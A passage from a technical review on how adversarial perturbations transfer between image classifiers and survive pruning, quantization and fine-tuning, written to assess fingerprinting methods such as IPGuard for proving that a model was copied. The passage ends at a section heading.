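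In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) compared many convolutional networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer of a network, CKA measures which images produce similar activity, then compares that pattern with another network's. Scores averaged 0.45 and fell in a narrow range, from 0.32 to 0.57. DenseNets were the least similar to other families, and the lowest score was between a VGG and a DenseNet.

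DenseNets were among the best source models in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, although they should be poor ones if CKA determined transfer. CKA also gives a pair of networks a single score, so it cannot predict both 58.7% transfer in one direction and 15.9% in the other. Klause and Bunzel report that a decision tree could predict the success of some types of transferred attack with over 90% accuracy. But the results varied between subsets of their data, so an owner could not yet rely on such a prediction for a new model.

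### Getting the same wrong answer

Targeted transfer between these networks was far weaker. For each photograph, Liu and colleagues chose a target class with a very different meaning from the true one and perturbed the photograph, again by about 23 per pixel on average, until the source model classified it as the target. The other networks gave the target class for only 0% to 4% of the images. Even among the three ResNets, the rate was only 1% to 4%. Larger perturbations did not increase transfer, and the highest rate was still only 10% when the target could appear anywhere in a network's top five answers.

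These figures come from a harder test than most fingerprints use, so they are weaker evidence than they appear that independent models will not match an owner's fingerprint. For a perturbation to make two networks classify a dog as a sea lion, it must push both towards the same unlikely class. A fingerprint made with an untargeted attack relies on a mistake that is easier to cause and that other models are more likely to share.

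Liu and colleagues moved a photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and recorded how all five networks classified it. The first wrong answer from each of the three ResNets was "orange". Further from the original photograph, the networks gave different wrong answers, even among the ResNets. This is only one image, but it suggests that independent models may agree more often on the first mistake across the boundary than on mistakes further away.

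### Convolutional networks and transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which typically cut an image into square patches and use a mechanism called self-attention to combine information from all of them. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared 69 ImageNet models, including convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids of the two. It included only models with 79% to 83% accuracy, so that large accuracy differences would not distort the results.

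They used 5,000 photographs and an iterative attack with 50 steps, which could change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255. For each pair of models A and B, they kept the images that both classified correctly. Write s(A→B) for the share of these on which a perturbation computed on A fools B. Their similarity score, SAT, is

SAT(A, B) = ln(100 × [s(A→B) + s(B→A)] / 2)

with a small positive floor in case both shares are zero. Suppose A's perturbations fool B on 30% of images and B's fool A on 10%. The average is 20%, so SAT is ln 20, or about 3.0. The highest possible score is ln 100, or about 4.6. Because the score averages the two directions, it hides lopsided transfer of the kind that Wu and colleagues found.

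The average score over the 69 architectures was 2.73, which corresponds to fooling about 15% of images. (This conversion slightly understates the true average, because Hwang and colleagues averaged the logarithms.)

Hwang and colleagues described each model by 13 features and trained a simpler model to predict SAT from the differences in these features between models. The most important feature was the basic type, such as convolutional network or transformer. The design of the stem (the first layers) and the size of the input image mattered about as much as choices like normalisation and attention. Efficient variants of convolution made little difference.

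They also divided the models into ten clusters with similar patterns of transfer. Four of the clusters are especially informative:

| Typical stem | Some of the models |
|---|---|
| Separate blocks of 16 × 16 pixels | ViT-S, DeiT-S, ResMLP-S24, gMLP-S |
| Separate blocks of 4 × 4 pixels | Swin-T, Twins-SVT-S, ConvNeXt-T |
| Overlapping 7 × 7 filters | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, SE-ResNet-50 |
| Overlapping 3 × 3 filters | EfficientNet-B2, RegNetY-32, MixNet-XL |

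ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, is in the same cluster as Swin-T, a transformer. They have the same kind of stem and the same normalisation and activation function. ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S are neither convolutional networks nor transformers, but they split images into 16 × 16 patches and cluster with ViT-S. A version of ViT with 32 × 32 patches is in a different cluster, mostly among convolutional networks. A model owner could therefore be wrong to assume that any transformer is safely different from a convolutional model.

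The stem's own effect is hard to isolate because designers tend to choose several features together. Models with 16 × 16 blocks usually also share a normalisation method and an activation function. Separating these effects would require training networks that differ in only one part.

SAT measures whether models are fooled, not whether they give the same wrong answer. However, Hwang and colleagues found that model pairs with higher SAT scores also gave the same wrong answer to more perturbed images. Architectural similarity should therefore increase fingerprint matches as well as untargeted transfer.

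### Training the same architecture again

Hwang and colleagues also trained or collected many versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-S. Some differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Others also had different optimisation settings, such as the learning rate, and a third group had different training recipes. The percentages here come from undoing the logarithm in SAT:

| What differs | ResNet-50: SAT | Fooled | ViT-S: SAT | Fooled |
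|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.23 | about 69% | 4.21 | about 67% |
| Optimisation settings | 4.05 | about 57% | 4.22 | about 68% |
| Training recipe | 3.27 | about 26% | 3.44 | about 31% |

Perturbations transfer about two thirds of the time to a network trained from a new seed, even though its starting weights are entirely different. This is the clearest evidence here that training data and architecture lead separate networks to similar weaknesses.

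Hwang and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture produces more diversity than changing the training recipe, but their logarithmic measure makes the recipe's effect look smaller than it is. For ResNet-50, changing the recipe reduces the share fooled from about 69% to 26%, while the average for different architectures is about 15%, so most of the drop occurs without changing the architecture. Many of the 69 architectures also came with their own recipes, so the rest of the drop isn't due to architecture alone.

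The training recipes for ResNet-50 included Mixup and CutMix, which train a network on blends or collages of two images, and methods that add a billion unlabelled images to the training data. The averages show that the training recipe affects transfer, but not how much of the effect comes from augmentation, extra data or the form of supervision.

Another way to compare networks is to draw their decision boundaries. Somepalli and colleagues did this in 2022 to ask whether neural networks can learn the same model twice. As Hwang and colleagues describe it, the method takes the plane through three images and compares the classes that two networks assign to points on it. Somepalli and colleagues sampled 500 such planes using CIFAR-10, with 2,500 points on each, and found that one architecture's boundary can vary with its starting weights.

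That finding is compatible with high transfer between seeds. A plane through three photographs includes large areas between them, where two networks may behave quite differently. SAT tests only the area immediately around real photographs, which is also where perturbation-based fingerprints lie. Hwang and colleagues found the plane-based score unstable on ImageNet. With roughly equal compute, its standard deviation was 1.54, compared with 0.77 for a version of SAT without the logarithm. This does not undermine the CIFAR-10 result, because ten classes give only 120 combinations of three, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes give more than 160 million.

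None of these comparisons isolates the effect of overlapping training data. The ImageNet models were trained mostly on the same photographs, so some of their shared weaknesses could come from particular images. However, the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues showed that perturbations can transfer without shared images. Liu and colleagues also sent their perturbed photographs to Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data and model they did not know. By their subjective judgement, 57% of the targeted perturbations from VGG-16 produced labels irrelevant to the picture, but only 2% produced labels close to the target.

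### Accuracy and size

Wu and colleagues attacked VGG-19 with perturbations from many other ImageNet networks, excluding other VGGs so that family similarity would not affect the results. The best source models had both high accuracy and few parameters, so high accuracy alone does not make a model the best source of transferable perturbations.

Low accuracy hurts transfer because an inaccurate classifier has learned a boundary that differs from the one accurate classifiers share. Wu and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10, using an iterative attack that changed each pixel by at most 10. ResNet-20 and a DenseNet had accuracies of 92.4% and 94.2%, and attacks built on one fooled the other on 85.9% and 92.9% of images. Attacks built on LeNet, an old and much smaller network with 76.9% accuracy, fooled each of them on only about 31%. Attacks built on those two networks fooled LeNet about 25% of the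 time, hardly more than its error rate of 23.1% on ordinary images.

Deeper networks were worse sources of transferable perturbations in an experiment with handwritten digits. Perturbations made on networks with two hidden layers fooled the other networks 48% to 53% of the time, compared with 29% to 31% for those made on networks with eight hidden layers. The attack was a single step with a limit of 40 per pixel. Wu and colleagues say they do not fully understand why depth has this effect. One possibility is that a deep network's gradient contains more fine detail that no other network shares.

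### Noisy gradients and adversarial training

Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to each other. This does not necessarily conflict with the role of aligned gradients in transfer, because a cosine close to zero can still be well above chance. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the chance level is only about 0.003.

The gradient at a single image may also be a poor guide to the wider trend. Wu and colleagues averaged the source model's gradient g over many slightly noisy versions of the image:

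G(x) = average of g(x + ξ), with ξ drawn from random noise

Averaging the source model's gradient over noisy versions of an image gave a direction closer to the other model's gradient, and using more versions brought it closer still. Fine details of the source model's loss tend to cancel out in the average, while broader trends remain. In attacks from DenseNet-121 on ResNet-152, averaging raised the share of images that fooled the model from 50.1% to 80.6%, with the same limit of 15 on the change to each pixel.

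Wu and colleagues also split a ResNet-34 gradient into its averaged direction and the remainder. On an example image, a small step in either direction changed ResNet-34's answer. A small step in the averaged direction also changed DenseNet-121's answer, but even a large step along the remainder did not. The remainder is roughly what an owner would want for a fingerprint, since it affects the source model but not an independent one, although it might not affect a copy either.

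Mild adversarial training of a source model should help transfer for a similar reason. Training against very small perturbations discourages a network from relying on its most fragile features. An attack with a larger size limit then has to change somewhat sturdier features, which other networks are more likely to use. The benefit has a limit, because a strongly trained source model may not use the fragile features that ordinary networks still rely on. Gu and colleagues note in their survey that gradients tend to be similar at neighbouring pixels, especially in robust models. A perturbation built from broad patches of similar gradients depends less on the fine details of one network.

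Strong adversarial training of the model under attack reduces transfer. The model becomes less sensitive to changes within the size limit, so a perturbation that crosses an ordinary network's boundary often fails to cross the adversarially trained model's. Consistent with this, Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training widened the gap between two models' boundaries. Gu and colleagues note that different networks rely on different image regions and that adversarial training increases the difference, which may also reduce transfer.

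Hwang and colleagues measured transfer among five adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The average SAT was 3.15, equivalent to a fooling rate of about 23%. SAT assumes that an attack almost always fools its own source model, and they acknowledge that adversarial training can break this assumption. Two robust networks could have nearly identical boundaries and still get a low score because the attack failed on both, so the low average doesn't prove that the five networks have very different boundaries.

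### Attacks designed to cross between families

An attacker who has several models can attack them all at once. Liu and colleagues average the probabilities p₁, …, p_k that k source models give to a target class, then look for a perturbed image x′ that makes

−log(α₁p₁(x′) + … + α_k p_k(x′))

as small as possible, where the weights α add up to one. If a perturbation works on several different networks, it is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.

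They attacked four of their five networks together and tested the result on the one left out. Untargeted perturbations fooled it on 94% to 100% of images, although they were smaller than before, at about 17 per pixel. With a size of about 30, targeted transfer rose well above the old ceiling of 4%, but it still depended on family:

| Network left out | Gave the target class |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 46% |
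| ResNet-101 | 43% |
| ResNet-152 | 38% |
| VGG-16 | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% |

When a ResNet was left out, the other two ResNets were still among the source models. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no other model from their own families in the group, and their rates were much lower.

Input-diversity attacks get a similar benefit from one source model. They randomly resize and pad the image at each step, so the perturbation has to work on many versions of it. A translation-invariant attack does the same with shifted versions. According to Gu and colleagues, combining several transformations usually works better than using one. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), a combination of input diversity, shifts and four source models fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average. The source models had only ordinary training, and the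 attack was not tailored to the defences.

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports an even higher average of over 98.6% for its own ensemble attack, but that average includes the four networks used to compute the perturbations. Another attack in the same comparison averages 94.8% over all seven networks and about 89% over the three that were not used to compute the perturbations. That is still very high transfer, though all the networks are convolutional.

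These attacks have greatly narrowed the gap between convolutional families for untargeted transfer, but the gap for targeted transfer has been harder to close. Wu and colleagues computed targeted perturbations on ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 together, with a limit of 20 per pixel, and counted a match if the target was in the other network's top five answers. Averaging the gradients raised the match rate from 28.1% to 56.8% on ResNet-152 and from 7.7% to 23.6% on VGG-13, so the difference between the two networks grew from about 20 percentage points to 33.

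The best evidence for transformers comes from Hwang and colleagues, who recomputed SAT for eight models of various types using attacks designed to transfer well. The scores correlated closely with those from the ordinary attack. A stronger attack may raise all the transfer rates, but largely the same pairs of models still seem to share the most perturbations.

### Which innocent models are most likely to match

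An independent model can give a fingerprint's recorded wrong answer only if it gets the perturbed image wrong, so the share of perturbed images that fool it is an upper limit on its matching rate. In Hwang and colleagues' measurements, that limit is about 69% for another ResNet-50 trained with a new seed, 26% for a ResNet-50 trained with a different recipe, and 15% on average for a pair of different architectures. With the earlier example's threshold of 60 matches in 100, only the ResNet-50 with a new seed would be at risk of a false accusation. These figures are averages for ordinary perturbations, and an owner can select fingerprint inputs that transfer less.

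The innocent model that is hardest to distinguish from a stolen copy is probably one that a competitor built through ordinary choices, using a popular architecture, a standard training recipe and the same public data as the owner. The risk of a false accusation may be higher if the owner's model is small and accurate, because Wu and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations transferred best from such models.

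The choice of independent models to test against can make a fingerprint look more distinctive than it is. A test set would produce few false matches if most of its models had unusual architectures or were adversarially trained, since adversarially trained models resist most perturbations regardless of their source. A demanding test would include many networks with the owner's architecture and training recipe but different random seeds, and would report their match rates separately instead of averaging them with easier cases.

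## Does a perturbation still work after pruning, quantization or fine-tuning?

Perturbations computed on a model usually still fool it after 8-bit quantization or moderate pruning. Heavier compression weakens them, and changing the right weights can stop most of them. Much of the evidence comes from security research on phones and cameras, which often run a compressed version of a public model. An attacker could compute a perturbation on the public model and use it against the device.

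### How each operation changes the weights

Pruning by size sets the smallest weights to zero. If t is the threshold, each weight wᵢ becomes

w′ᵢ = wᵢ if |wᵢ| ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Quantization moves each weight to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, give a common rule for 8 bits:

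w_q = round(w/s + z)

Here s is the spacing between levels, and z shifts the result to fit the available whole numbers. Within the covered range, rounding changes a weight by at most about s/2.

The linear classifier from earlier gives a feel for the sizes involved. Suppose its weights follow a bell curve, and the quantization levels cover four standard deviations on either side of zero. The angle θ between the old and new weights is then as follows:

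| Change | cos θ |
|---|---|
| Round to 8 bits | above 0.999 |
| Round to 4 bits | about 0.99 |
| Remove the smallest 50% of weights | 0.96 |
| Remove the smallest 75% | 0.85 |
| Remove a random 50% | 0.71 |
| Remove the smallest 90% | 0.66 |

Removing the smallest half of the weights rotates the decision boundary only slightly, because those weights contribute only about 7% of the sum of the squared weights. If the image stays at distance 1 from the boundary, a perturbation along the old weights needs a length of 1.04 to cross it. Pruning 90% of the weights raises that length to 1.5. Real networks have many layers, and small changes can grow from one layer to the next, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers.

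Fine-tuning has no such built-in limit. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so it tends to change the model's answers. Pruning by size removes the smallest weights, which tend to affect the answers least. Further training can therefore move the decision boundary more than pruning does, although a short run at a low learning rate may hardly move it.

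After pruning a network, engineers usually fine-tune it to recover lost accuracy. Most published results for pruned models therefore measure the combined effect of pruning and fine-tuning.

### Pruning

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2018), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, pruned two small convolutional networks, LeNet5 for handwritten digits and CifarNet for CIFAR-10. They retrained each pruned network for at least 300 passes through the data. They used three iterative attacks, including DeepFool, which searches for a very small perturbation. They computed perturbations on the full model and tested them on the pruned ones, and vice versa.

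Perturbations from the full model still worked on lightly pruned versions. They transferred least when the network had just enough weights left to keep its accuracy, but even then pruning gave only slight protection. With fewer weights than that, accuracy fell quickly on both perturbed and ordinary images.

In the other direction, perturbations from lightly pruned models worked well on the full model. The paper contradicts itself about perturbations from heavily pruned models, which do not work on the full model according to its results section but are effective according to its conclusion. The results section is more believable because it cites specific curves for the failure and attributes it to the very different features that such sparse networks use.

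Zhao and colleagues also trained two versions of each full network from different random starting weights. DeepFool's perturbations transferred between the two CifarNets 60% of the time, but only 7% of the time between the two LeNet5s. A perturbation that still works after pruning is therefore much better evidence of copying for LeNet5 than for CifarNet.

In *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022) report that which weights a thief removes matters more than how many. They trained four architectures on CIFAR-10, pruned them to between a half and one thirty-second of their weights, and fine-tuned them for 40 passes. The perturbations could change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255. With ordinary pruning at low compression, perturbations from the full model transferred reasonably well. The pruned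 models' accuracy on the perturbed images generally rose with compression up to a point and then fell.

Random pruning blocked more of the transfer at low compression, which fits the gap between 0.96 and 0.71 in the linear example. The most effective method removed the weights with the largest positive value of

sum over images of ∂loss(f(x + δ), y) / ∂wᵢ

so it targeted weights that contribute to mistakes on perturbed images. When O'Brien Weiss and colleagues applied it across the whole network, the pruned models classified the full model's perturbed images almost as accurately as ordinary ones. Fresh perturbations still fooled them. The boundary had moved away from the old perturbations without becoming any harder to cross.

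This should worry an owner, because a thief who holds the weights can compute perturbations and use them to choose which weights to prune, without seeing the owner's fingerprint. The results may overstate how well the method works, though, because the experiment used perturbed training images both to choose the weights and to test the result. A secret set of inputs could be harder to defeat.

Universal perturbations, which add the same pattern to every image, behave similarly. Matachana, Co and colleagues (*Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, 2020) trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They removed the least active 30% of units from one block of each trained network, then fine-tuned the network. Perturbations computed on the pruned models did as much damage to the full model as those computed on the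 full model itself.

Perturbations from a network pruned during training were only about half as harmful to the full model. Matachana and colleagues conclude that transfer between pruned and full models is limited, but this holds only for pruning during training. The network pruned this way learns different features, and they don't say it started from the full model's weights. In an ownership dispute, it would look more like an independent model than a modified copy.

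### The 2023 benchmark

Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, removed 10% to 50% of the filters from four convolutional networks and fine-tuned them. They found little difference between the pruned models and their base models under seven attacks. Much of that similarity is uninformative, because several attacks used very large perturbations. The iterative attack PGD, for example, could change each pixel by up to 0.3. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is almost ten times the limit O'Brien Weiss and colleagues used, and enough to defeat nearly any network.

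A better test is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 images perturbed against ResNet-50:

| Network tested | Ordinary images | Carlini–Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 68.3% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-50, 30% of filters removed | 82.0% | 72.7% | 7.5% |
| ResNet-50, 50% of filters removed | 70.4% | 60.4% | 8.3% |
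| MobileNet | 79.2% | 78.5% | 12.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.3% | 83.0% | 11.5% |
| VGG-19 | 79.6% | 78.5% | 8.6% |

The small perturbations lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 and its pruned versions by between 9 and 10 percentage points each, but lowered that of the other architectures by about 1 point or less. The large ones severely lowered the accuracy of every network. Small perturbations, unlike large ones, can therefore distinguish a pruned model from a different architecture. Vora and colleagues do not make this point.

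Vora and colleagues describe the perturbations as coming from the base model, but also describe an attacker who trains a stand-in for it. If they used a stand-in, the table shows only that the same small perturbations work on networks with the same architecture. The table also has no row for a ResNet-50 trained from another random seed, which would have shown whether a shared architecture is enough.

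### Different perturbations from nearly the same network

Even light pruning can change a network's adversarial perturbations much more than the linear example suggests. In *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning*, Wang, Wu and Chen (2022) made five pruned versions of each of four ImageNet networks, each time removing a random half of the smallest 70% of weights, without retraining. Perturbations from two versions of the same network were almost at right angles, with a cosine only slightly higher than for two different networks. For two versions of a linear classifier with normally distributed weights, pruned the same way, the cosine would have been about 0.94.

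The perturbations could still transfer. Wang and colleagues compared the directions of perturbations averaged over ten images, but did not test whether a perturbation made for one pruned version fooled another. Tramèr and colleagues found dozens of perpendicular directions that fooled a single network, so two attacks may find different ones. An owner should check a suspect model's answers on the stored inputs, rather than recompute the perturbations on the suspect and look for a resemblance.

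### Quantization

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization after training had almost no effect on transfer, whether or not they had pruned the model first. Zhao and colleagues quantized both the weights and the activations (the values passed between layers), and similarly found that attacks worked about equally well at all precisions above 8 bits. At 4 bits, perturbations transferred less well in both directions, though the loss was modest for most attacks.

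They attribute the loss mainly to clipping. Their 4-bit format left one bit for the whole-number part and three for the fraction, so it cut large values down to a low maximum, and several weights of different sizes could end up equal. The quantized model then no longer shows which of those weights was largest in the full model, so an attack computed on it may change the wrong pixels. The 4-bit row in the linear example assumes levels that cover a wide enough range to avoid most clipping, so it is more optimistic than this experiment.

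O'Brien Weiss and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantization muted small perturbations and amplified large ones. Suppose a network rounds an activation to the nearest 0.5, so an exact value of 2.30 becomes 2.5. A perturbation that lowers the exact value by 0.01 has no effect after rounding, but one that lowers it by 0.10 gives 2.20, which rounds to 2.0. The rounded value falls by 0.5, five times the original change. Such jumps are most likely to change the network's answer for inputs very close to the decision boundary.

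### How rounding hides gradients

The same example shows why a quantized model can look more robust than it is, an effect called gradient masking. If the network rounds its activations, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the computed gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction. A larger step in the right direction would still cross the boundary.

Software can also hide gradients. The quantization tool that Shen and colleagues used could not compute gradients, so they ran only three of their seven attacks on quantized models. They conclude that quantization preserves robustness better than pruning or distillation, but they tested the pruned and distilled models against a harder set of attacks. They also made new perturbations for each model, so their results show how easily an attacker can fool that model directly, not whether old perturbations transfer. *Relationship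 between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, notes that experiments on compression and robustness have produced contradictory results. Some of the disagreement probably comes from mixing up direct attacks and transfer.

One way to detect gradient masking in a quantized model is to attack it with perturbations computed on a full-precision model. Matachana and colleagues did this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using weights and activations of 2, 3 and 4 bits. Universal perturbations computed on the quantized models produced error rates of about 54% to 63% on those models, while perturbations from the full-precision model produced 67% or more. The transferred perturbations worked better even though they were computed without access to the quantized models, which suggests that quantization masked the gradients without making the models harder to fool.

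Transfer was also asymmetric. Perturbations from the full-precision model worked well on the quantized ones, but perturbations from the quantized models had limited effect on the full-precision one. An attack without access to the gradients produces poor perturbations that don't transfer well to any model, so this asymmetry doesn't show that the two kinds of model have very different decision boundaries.

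The effect did not appear on SVHN, where the quantized models were about as easy to fool as the full-precision one. Matachana and colleagues quantized during training, so their quantized models may not strictly be modified copies.

Gradient masking does not protect a thief from fingerprinting, because the owner computes the perturbations on their own model. If that model is quantized, the owner can take the gradients from its full-precision version, as O'Brien Weiss and colleagues did.

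### Fine-tuning a public model

Developers often download a model trained on a large collection of images and adapt it to their own task. The simplest way is to freeze most of the network and train only a new final layer. Write the network as h(e(x)), where the encoder e turns an image into a list of features and h turns the features into class scores. With e frozen, a perturbation δ shifts the features by exactly the same amount as before:

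Δ = e(x + δ) − e(x)

If h is linear with weights v_k for class k, the score for class k changes by v_k · Δ. An attacker who knows only the encoder can make Δ large and so has a good chance of crossing some decision boundary of the new classifier.

Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, exploited copied layers in this way without needing to know what the new model was for. The approach should be less reliable against a final classifier with several layers, which can respond less predictably to the same shift in features. In a survey from the same year, *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, they suggest that access to a compressed model may enable further attacks, much as access to the copied layers does.

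Full fine-tuning can also change the encoder, so the shift becomes e′(x + δ) − e′(x), which may be smaller or point in a different direction. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) designs one universal perturbation on a public encoder and considers developers who fine-tune either the final linear layer or the whole encoder. Ban and Dong's 2022 work on pre-trained adversarial perturbations also assumed that the attacker knows the public model. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) extends that setting to pre-trained vision transformers and lets the attacker tailor the perturbation to a particular image.

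*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) both propose defences that assume an attacker's perturbations still work after ordinary fine-tuning, whatever task the developer chooses. This assumption is weaker evidence than a measured transfer rate. It also concerns perturbations optimised to damage many models at once, which are much stronger than those in fingerprint inputs near the boundary.

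The pruning and quantization experiments provide some indirect evidence about fine-tuning. Above 8 bits, almost the only difference between Zhao and colleagues' quantized networks and the original was 300 or more passes of further training, and perturbations still transferred. But the networks had already learned that data well, so more training on it was unlikely to move the decision boundary much. Training on new data would be more likely to move it.

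### The same task or a new one

A model fine-tuned for the same task can still give the wrong answer that the owner recorded. Fine-tuning for a new task may remove the recorded class. Targeted transfer in the usual sense is then impossible, but the perturbation can still fool the model.

*Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) suggests that a perturbation might still work on a fine-tuned model with new classes because each of that model's class scores may be roughly a weighted sum of the original model's scores. Suppose the original model scores a picture 5 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 2.5 for "truck", and a perturbation changes these scores to 2, 3 and 2.5, so the model answers "dog". A fine-tuned model has two classes, "feline", scored as 0.9 × cat + 0.1 × dog, and "vehicle", scored the same as truck. The perturbation lowers its "feline" score from 4.6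 to 2.1, below the 2.5 for "vehicle", so the fine-tuned model is fooled too, but its wrong answer, "vehicle", is unrelated to the original model's "dog".

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) tries to control which answer the new model gives. It counts an attack as successful only if the model predicts the expected label, which is much closer to what a fingerprint needs. The paper notes that the earlier attacks it builds on were all untargeted. Their success on a fine-tuned model shows that the model is still vulnerable, but gives little evidence of whether its wrong answers would match a record.

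### Which changes destroy the most transfer

From least to most damaging, the likely order is:

| Change to the model | Transfer lost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | Almost none | Measured by O'Brien Weiss and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues |
| New final layer for the same task, encoder frozen | Probably little | The features shift exactly as before |
| Moderate pruning, then retraining | Usually little | Measured by Zhao and colleagues and Matachana and colleagues |
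| 4-bit quantization | Some | Measured by Zhao and colleagues on small networks |
| Full fine-tuning for the same task | Some, depending on length and data | Mostly indirect |
| Very heavy pruning | Often substantial, along with accuracy | Measured, but with conflicting accounts |
| Full fine-tuning for a new task | Probably most matching answers | The recorded classes may disappear |
| Pruning aimed at perturbations | Most | Measured by O'Brien Weiss and colleagues |

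Adversarial fine-tuning probably belongs near the bottom as well, since Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training roughly doubled the distance between two models' decision boundaries. The middle rows could easily be in a different order. A few passes of fine-tuning at a low learning rate should do less damage than 4-bit quantization, and long fine-tuning on new photographs could do more than heavy pruning.

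The studies disagree most about pruning. Vora and colleagues saw almost no effect from removing half the filters, while O'Brien Weiss and colleagues saw transfer weaken as compression increased. These results probably differ mainly because the perturbation sizes differed, though the second group also pruned much further, keeping only one weight in 32. On quantization below 8 bits, Zhao and colleagues found weaker transfer in both directions between the full-precision and quantized models, whereas Matachana and colleagues found that perturbations from the full-precision model still worked well. These two studies differ in almost every respect, including the networks, the quantization scheme and the use of universal perturbations, so an owner can't tell which result to expect.

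## How are fingerprints built, and how near the decision boundary should they lie?

As in the linear example, a fingerprint input has to lie far enough past the source model's boundary to fool copies, but not so far that it fools independent models too. Fingerprinting schemes differ mainly in how they choose this distance and in how many boundaries they use.

In 2017, Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan proposed an early scheme of this kind, a watermark called frontier stitching. The owner perturbs some images, assigns labels to them and adds them to the training data. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) uses a fingerprint instead, partly because watermarking can lower accuracy and some models are too hard to retrain. One watermarking method lowered an ImageNet model's accuracy by 0.5% to embed only 20 inputs.

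### Just past one boundary

To build one IPGuard input, the owner goes through these steps:

1. Take a training image that the source model puts in some class i.
2. Pick another class j, preferably the one that the source model considers least likely for this image.
3. Change the image by gradient descent to reduce max(0, s_i − s_j + k) + max(0, s_t − s_i), where s_i and s_j are the scores of the two classes and s_t is the highest score of any other class.
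4. Stop when the sum reaches zero, and store the image with the answer j.

The first term reaches zero once class j leads class i by at least k. The second reaches zero once no third class scores higher than i. The earlier cat picture scores 5.1 for "cat", 4.6 for "dog" and −2 for "truck". If the owner wants "dog" to lead by k = 1, the sum starts at 1.5 and reaches zero when, for example, the scores are 4.4 for "cat" and 5.5 for "dog". The image is then on the dog side of the boundary between cats and dogs, and k determines how far inside.

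Cao and colleagues made 100 such inputs for a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10. They tested them on 15 modified copies, which they had fine-tuned, partly retrained or pruned, and on 80 independent models. They also built fingerprints with three ordinary attacks. These are the matching rates of the worst-matching copy and the best-matching independent model:

| Method | Lowest rate among copies | Highest rate among independent models |
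|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 74% | 78% |
| Iterative attack | 9% | 3% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 70% | 7% |
| IPGuard | 71% | 9% |

The one-step attack overshoots the boundary, so its inputs match some independent models as closely as they match copies. The iterative attack stops as soon as the source model gives the wrong answer, which leaves its inputs so close to the boundary that most of them no longer match a heavily pruned copy. The Carlini–Wagner attack and IPGuard let the owner choose a distance in between, and each leaves a gap in match rate of more than 60 percentage points between copies and independent models.

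IPGuard's advantage over the Carlini–Wagner attack is speed. It made the 100 inputs in 38 seconds, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took five and a half hours because it searches for the smallest change to each image. On CIFAR-100, IPGuard's perturbations were about twice as large on average as the Carlini–Wagner attack's (1.29 against 0.64), but the fingerprints worked equally well. For a fingerprint, an input's distance from the boundary seems to matter more than its distance from the original image.

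The independent models included 50 ResNet20 networks trained from other random seeds, and none of them gave the same label as the source model on more than 9% of the IPGuard inputs. That is surprisingly low, since Hwang and colleagues found that ordinary perturbations fooled a network trained from a new seed about two thirds of the time. The two studies used different networks, but the way IPGuard constructs its inputs probably explains much of the gap. The inputs only just cross the source model's boundary into an implausible class, so another network is unlikely to classify them the same way.

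As k grows, the matching rates of copies and independent models both rise. At first the copies' rates rise faster, and later the independent models' rates do. To find the best compromise, Cao and colleagues used a measure called ARUC:

ARUC = ∫₀¹ min{R(t), U(t)} dt

R(t) is the share of copies that the owner flags at a threshold t, and U(t) is the share of independent models that the owner clears. Unlike AUC, ARUC rewards a wide gap between the match rates of copies and independent models. If every copy matches on 70% of inputs and every independent model on 10%, the AUC is 1.0 and the ARUC is 0.6. If the rates are 52% and 50%, the AUC is still 1.0, but the ARUC drops to 0.02, and the owner could easily misjudge the next suspect.

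IPGuard's best ARUC was 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 1.00 on CIFAR-100 and 0.98 on ImageNet. But Cao and colleagues chose the best settings using the same suspect models on which they reported results, whereas an owner has to choose k before seeing a suspect. They also did not test extracted copies. In harder tests on CIFAR-10, with distilled and adversarially trained copies among the suspects, Yang and colleagues reported an AUC of only 0.715 for IPGuard, and Geng and colleagues reported 0.675.

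### Better survival, worse uniqueness

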